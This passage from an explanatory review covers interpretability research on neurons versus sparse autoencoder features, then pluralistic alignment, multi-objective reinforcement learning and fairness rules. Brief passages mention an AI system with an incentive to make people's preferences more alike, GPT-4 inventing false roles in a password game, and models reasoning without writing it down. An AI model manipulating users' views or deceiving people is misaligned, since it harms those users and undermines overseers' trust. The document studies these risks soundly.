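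Shabalin and colleagues found a related weakness when they compared their autoencoder with a method that builds its dictionary directly from recorded activations. The two had similar label scores, but on inspection the autoencoder's features were mostly objects such as hats and faces, while the other method's were mostly colours, textures and regions. The empty-prompt test is the best evidence for the labels, because a label that merely sounded plausible would not predict pictures GPT-4o had not seen. However, the test covers only down.2.1.

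Accurate reconstruction doesn't prove understanding. In early attempts on FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues trained autoencoders that explained more than 60% of the variation while over 99% of their features were dead. A few directions held most of the variation, so the autoencoders could do well by describing only those. Rescaling the activations before training reduced the dead features to under 30%. Besides measuring reconstruction, Surkov and colleagues changed features and observed the effect. This shows what changing a feature does, but a full explanation would also have to cover how the network computes the feature and how later blocks use it.

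### The return to individual neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata challenged the reason for using sparse autoencoders in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the early evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, now thinks researchers misread it. The neuron for cats and cars apparently responded to a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026).

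Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. After retraining, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, up from almost none. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative outputs separately. About 7% have two related jobs. Many responses that seem unrelated are extensions of an earlier one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

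If this is right, researchers could avoid training a dictionary, choosing its size and dealing with its errors. Two studies of language models also support this idea. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that they could describe a model's computation as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. They concede that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

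*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a report from Anthropic, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron responds to two inputs with little in common, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, but adds the name "John" for both. The companion report, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons can steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

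These results do not directly contradict the work on image generators, where features did better than neurons. But both image studies judged neurons by the pictures that activated them most, and the "John" neuron would look like a mixture on such a test. A fairer test would compare what neurons and features add to a picture.

Critics think Cammarata's conclusion goes too far. The news report quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who puts current understanding of the best models' inner workings below 0.01%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous forum post (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied Tigges's 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each fragment of text fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the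 number needed rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron is readable, explaining a large model's output therefore means reading far more neurons than explaining a small one's.

Meanwhile, some researchers have given less priority to explaining models completely. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down fully into understandable parts, but Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One example is inspecting activations for reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

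## 2024 to 2026: pluralistic alignment and training for several objectives

In 2024 Terekhov also worked on two projects about conflicting goals: the workshop on pluralistic alignment and the paper with Gulcehre on multi-objective reinforcement learning, which means training with several separate rewards. The paper hardly mentions people, which limits its overlap with the workshop.

### How averaging removes disagreement

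Suppose 60% of a city's residents support closing its centre to private cars and 40% oppose it. Developers train a chatbot on residents' choices between a "yes" answer and a "no" answer. Under the usual formula, the reward model fits these choices best when "yes" scores 0.405 points more than "no". At this stage, the small gap between the scores still reflects the 60–40 split.

The next stage mostly removes the minority view, even though the reward model made no mistake. The developers adjust the chatbot to score highly, and "yes" always scores higher, so without a penalty the chatbot would say "yes" every time. Developers usually limit this by penalizing the chatbot for drifting from the starting model. In theory, training then multiplies the odds of "yes" by e^(0.405/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the odds become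 about 58 to 1, so the chatbot says "yes" 98% of the time. It would reproduce the 60:40 split only if β were 1.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that fitting models to an average preference treats human variation as noise. They compared several language models' answers with survey answers from the United States and Japan, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured the distance between the two sets of answers, where 0 means that the model's answers are distributed exactly as people's are. For the larger of two Llama 2 models, training increased the distance from 0.37 to 0.53 for the United States and from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japan. The distance between the two countries was 0.26, so the trained model differed more from each country than the countries differed from each other.

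The distance rose in every comparison except GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the team was unsure whether the two versions of the model corresponded. However, averaged preferences can't be the only cause, because one of the trained models, Alpaca, also moved away from the human answers after learning from example answers rather than preferences.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The roadmap defines three ways in which a model can be pluralistic, and each would handle the question about cars differently.

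An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers at once. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. The chatbot would present the case for closing the centre, the case against, and perhaps a compromise such as closing it at weekends. Deciding what belongs in the window is difficult. If the window is too wide, the chatbot gives a fringe view the same standing as a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, though they note that language models are bad at this.

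A steerable model takes on a particular perspective when asked. It would argue for closure as a cycling campaigner might, or against it as a worried shopkeeper might, regardless of the 60:40 split. Somebody has to decide which perspectives to allow, and the model may stereotype people, since some shopkeepers would welcome the change.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population does, so it would say "yes" in 60% of conversations and "no" in 40%. This is useful for trying out a survey before asking real people, but it is a poor way to give advice because each user gets one side by chance. The model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It requires a definite population, and counting commuters as well as residents might reverse the result here.

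According to the roadmap, a model can't do all of this at once. For example, an answer that presents both sides can't also be a "yes" or a "no".

Small changes to the definitions also matter. *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, a survey of the field by Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), defines reasonable answers as those that the majority of the population would agree on. Taken literally, this would exclude the "no" answer, which 40% of residents support. They probably didn't intend this, because their example of an Overton answer covers a range of political views.

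### The NeurIPS 2024 workshop

The first Pluralistic Alignment Workshop took place on 14 December 2024 at NeurIPS in Vancouver. NeurIPS's *Pluralistic Alignment Workshop* page lists nine organisers, with Terekhov first. The list is not alphabetical, so his position may reflect a leading role. The other organisers are Gulcehre, Moksh Jain, Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Mitchell Gordon, Dongyeop Kang, Amy Zhang and He He. Gordon also co-authored the roadmap.

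According to its website, *Pluralistic AI* (2026), the second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop aims to bring diverse perspectives, values and expertise into alignment, partly by learning from existing methods of government and consensus-building. The 2024 programme covered similar topics. Its keynote speakers included the philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Michael Bernstein and Melanie Mitchell. Two of the shorter talks were *Toward Democracy Levels for AI* and *Representative Social Choice: From Learning Theory to AI Alignment*.

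*PAL*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, offered a direct remedy for averaging. Its reward model places answers and people in the same abstract space and predicts that each person will prefer the answer closer to their own ideal point. The method builds everyone's ideal point from a few shared types, so it needs only a few choices from a new user to estimate theirs. For the question about cars, it could learn two typical positions instead of one compromise. On preferences about text summaries, generated pictures and partly artificial personas, the method was as accurate as the best existing reward models and more efficient. Chen and colleagues also concluded that researchers need to collect preference data in ways that capture more of people's differences.

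Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) address fairness over time in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*. A single decision often cannot satisfy everyone, but a series of decisions can, which they call "temporal pluralism". In their example, an assistant books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. No single dinner suits all five, but the assistant can make sure that each friend regularly gets a restaurant they like.

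Terekhov helped organise the workshop but is not listed as an author of any of the more than 40 papers in its programme. The organisers also accepted a paper that criticises the field, so Terekhov's role doesn't imply agreement with these papers.

### One network for many trade-offs

Terekhov and Gulcehre's multi-objective paper is about agents that must balance several rewards. A mining cart, for instance, should bring back ore but also save fuel, and how far it should travel depends on how much the owner cares about each. Some earlier methods trained and stored a separate policy for every trade-off, which becomes impractical for large problems. Others used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of every action and can become unstable with large networks.

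Terekhov and Gulcehre instead train a single network that receives the weights as part of its input. In each practice run, the program draws random weights that add up to 1, such as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent's reward is the weighted sum of the separate rewards. After training, a user can choose a trade-off by entering new weights. The main version, MOPPO, adapts proximal policy optimisation to this task. A simpler version, MOA2C, included for comparison, did clearly worse.

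They tried three main ways of giving the network the weights. The "multi-body" network has a separate first layer for each objective and combines their outputs according to the weights. The "merge" network turns the weights and the agent's situation into two lists of numbers and multiplies the lists item by item. In the third design, a small extra network uses the weights to produce the main network's last layer.

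The tests used three simple simulated worlds. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine on a grid finds bigger treasures if it spends more fuel, and all the versions solved it. Minecart has rewards for two kinds of ore and for saving fuel. In Reacher, a two-jointed robot arm gets a reward for being close to each of four targets.

Two measures summarise how well an agent covers the possible trade-offs. Hypervolume is the size of the region of results that the agent can match or beat, above a fixed minimum. With two objectives and a minimum of (0, 0), an agent that can reach (3, 1) and (1, 3) has two overlapping rectangles that together cover an area of 5. Expected utility is the agent's average weighted reward when the weights on the objectives are chosen at random. Higher is better for both, and each figure below is an average of five training runs.

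| Method | Minecart, hypervolume | Minecart, expected utility | Reacher, hypervolume (tens of millions) | Reacher, expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPPO, multi-body | 132.7 | 0.27 | 2.64 | 19.1 |
| MOPPO, merge | 84.2 | 0.03 | 3.33 | 21.7 |
| Envelope Q-learning | 104.7 | 0.34 | 2.73 | 19.8 |
| Pareto Conditioned Networks | not tested | not tested | 1.91 | 15.4 |

The last two rows show earlier methods. Pareto Conditioned Networks can't handle the chance events in the standard Minecart. In a version without chance events, they had a lower hypervolume than the multi-body network (106.7 against 136.2) and about the same expected utility.

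The best version of MOPPO beat the earlier methods on hypervolume in both worlds, but it was a different version each time. The merge network was the best of the three designs on Reacher and the worst on Minecart, so the results don't show which design is best in general. Part of MOPPO's lead also comes from how the methods were evaluated. Its agents could choose actions partly at random, which lets them cover more trade-offs, while the earlier methods always chose the action they rated highest.

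Envelope Q-learning achieved the highest expected utility on Minecart. This counts against MOPPO, because expected utility is close to what MOPPO is supposed to maximise. One reason may be that MOPPO rescales the rewards so that large ones don't dominate, which changes the trade-off slightly. In a separate test, the merge network did better without this rescaling. The comparison also favoured Envelope Q-learning, whose training sometimes collapsed, because Terekhov and Gulcehre reported the best point of each of its runs but the end of each run for the other methods.

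They had a similar problem with their own agents, which stopped exploring if they became too predictable too early. The standard remedy is a bonus for randomness, but the results depend heavily on its size. With the merge network on Minecart, a bonus of 0.01 gave a hypervolume of 84, while 0.001 gave almost zero. Their alternative automatically adjusts the bonus to meet a target level of randomness that falls during training. Three schedules for the target gave hypervolumes of 74 to 81, so the method saves tuning but does not improve on a well-chosen fixed bonus.

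Terekhov and Gulcehre don't connect this work to human values. In their introduction, they mention others' work on balancing accuracy against fairness in credit scoring and criminal justice, and performance against safety, but their experiments involve only ore, fuel, treasure and distances. The connection comes from the roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues, who recommend multi-objective reinforcement learning as a way to avoid reducing everything to one score. They also call for tests of whether a language model can shift between trade-offs on request, as MOPPO's network does on a small scale. To use MOPPO for pluralistic alignment, developers would have to give each group of people its own reward and decide who sets the weights.

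### Three policies and two groups

Weighted sums can also miss a fair compromise. Suppose three policies give two groups (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If the first group has weight w and the second 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. For any w, one of the first two scores at least 5, so no weighted sum selects (4, 4), even though neither of the other policies is better for both groups. Terekhov and Gulcehre acknowledge that their method therefore misses the parts of the range of best trade-offs that curve inwards. The version of Deep Sea Treasure they used has no such parts.

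A rule that maximises the result of the worse-off group does select (4, 4), because the other policies leave one group with nothing. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods in Shetty and colleagues' survey, applies this rule to language models. The roadmap gives a formula that covers both rules and everything between them:

W = (average of u^(1 − α))^(1/(1 − α)),

where u is each group's result and α says how much inequality matters. With α = 0 the formula is a plain average, and as α grows it approaches the worse-off rule. In this example, (4, 4) comes out ahead once α exceeds about 0.24, so a fairly weak dislike of inequality is enough.

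If a fair coin decides between the first two policies, each group gets 5 on average, which is better for both than 4, but every toss still leaves one group with nothing. The worse-off rule selects the coin toss if it is applied to the averages, and (4, 4) if it is applied to the actual outcomes.

If the decision comes up repeatedly, the groups can take turns, and their score depends on how often their totals are checked. Klassen and colleagues suggest scoring a series of decisions by multiplying everyone's running totals from every check, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. Over two rounds, taking turns gives each group 10, while choosing (4, 4) twice gives each 8. With one check at the end, taking turns scores 100 and (4, 4) scores 64. With a check after each round, taking turns scores zero because one group has nothing after the first round, while (4, 4) scores 4 × 4 × 8 × 8 =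 1,024.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group, lists further options, such as counting only the final state, averaging over time, or judging a series by its worst moment. An agent that takes turns also needs to remember whose turn it is. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't provide for this, because its rewards normally depend only on the latest step.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes a rule that is easier to check: a group making up a given percentage of the people affected should be able to influence at least that percentage of decisions. Under this rule, the 40% who oppose closing the city centre should get their way on about four in ten of the city's comparable decisions. The paper adds that a good method would also consider how strongly each decision affects people, which a simple count ignores.

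### Criticisms and replies

Kasirzadeh (2024) remarked in passing that papers in this field are mostly about how to bring more people's perspectives into alignment, with little concern for safety. She was speaking in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published two months before the workshop. Safety is a real difficulty here, because a model that adopts any perspective on request gives an attacker a ready-made pretext, much like the false roles that GPT-4 invented in the 2023 password game.

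The roadmap does allow for safety, since it lets developers exclude dangerous answers from the Overton window and supports steering only within an acceptable range. But it leaves open who should set those limits. Some of the workshop papers also raise safety problems. Klassen and colleagues point out that people are easier to satisfy when they want the same things, so an AI system could have an incentive to make their preferences more alike. However, in March 2026 Shetty and colleagues listed safety risks among the understudied aspects of the field, so Kasirzadeh's observation still seems right.

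Kasirzadeh's main complaint was that most of these projects have little basis in theories of value pluralism, which psychologists, economists and anthropologists have long studied. Developers choose which values to include, whom to ask, how to measure the answers and how to combine them, often without giving reasons. The workshop paper *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) separates these choices from the question of who has the authority to make them. A company could consult thousands of people about minor details and call the result pluralistic while deciding everything important itself. Kasirzadeh calls this "value-washing" and proposes "value cards" to keep track of such choices.

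The abstract of *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* is harsher, calling recent pluralistic efforts "theoretically fragile and democratically suspect". But Sorensen and colleagues never claim in the roadmap that there is one correct kind of pluralism, and they state that they aren't trying to settle whom AI should serve. This answers the criticism about false universality but not the one about authority.

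Lazar's keynote, "Philosophical Foundations for Pluralistic Alignment" (Stone 2025, *NeurIPS Keynote*), was on the same gap. His earlier essay *Power and AI* suggests the approach he likely took. There he argues that good ends are not enough to justify power, because it also matters how people exercise it and whether they have the right to. On that view, a chatbot that matched the 60:40 split perfectly could still lack legitimacy if a company alone had chosen the rule.

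Another objection concerns the mathematics. Many philosophers who believe in plural values think some values have no common scale, so no amount of one makes up for a loss of another. The roadmap acknowledges that tests based on trade-offs, and most of machine learning, are incompatible with this view. The three-policy example has the same weakness, since it assumes that a point is worth as much to one group as to the other.

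Other critics accept pluralism but think it is incomplete. *From Talk to Triage* calls for identifying the values that matter in a particular task and for judging a system by its actions as well as its stated values. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that AI systems should bring disagreement into the open. It also notes an unsolved measurement problem, which is that a scoring guide one group of evaluators considers pluralistic may not seem so to another.

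### The 2026 workshop and the state of the field

ICML, another of the largest machine-learning conferences, lists a direct successor to the 2024 meeting, the *Second Pluralistic Alignment Workshop*, scheduled for 11 July 2026 in Seoul. Neither Terekhov nor Gulcehre was an organiser. Wan, Sap, Kang and Zhang stayed on from 2024, and JinYeong Bak, Yohan Jo, Liwei Jiang, Taylor Sorensen and Kshitish Ghate joined them. Sorensen and Jiang both co-wrote the roadmap. The announced speakers included Gordon, an organiser in 2024, and Kasirzadeh, one of the field's critics.

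The subject has also spread to language technology conferences. The PANDORA Workshop's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a meeting in Budapest in October, and ACL's *The First Workshop on Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* (2026) announced one in Zhuhai, China, in November.

Steerability has received the most research of the three kinds of pluralism, probably because it is easier to test and because companies want products that users can customise. Shetty and colleagues' overview lists about 30 methods for steerable models, 18 for distributional ones and only nine for Overton pluralism, which they say needs more work. Several of the steerable methods train language models on more than one objective, so other researchers have brought the general approach of the multi-objective paper to language models.
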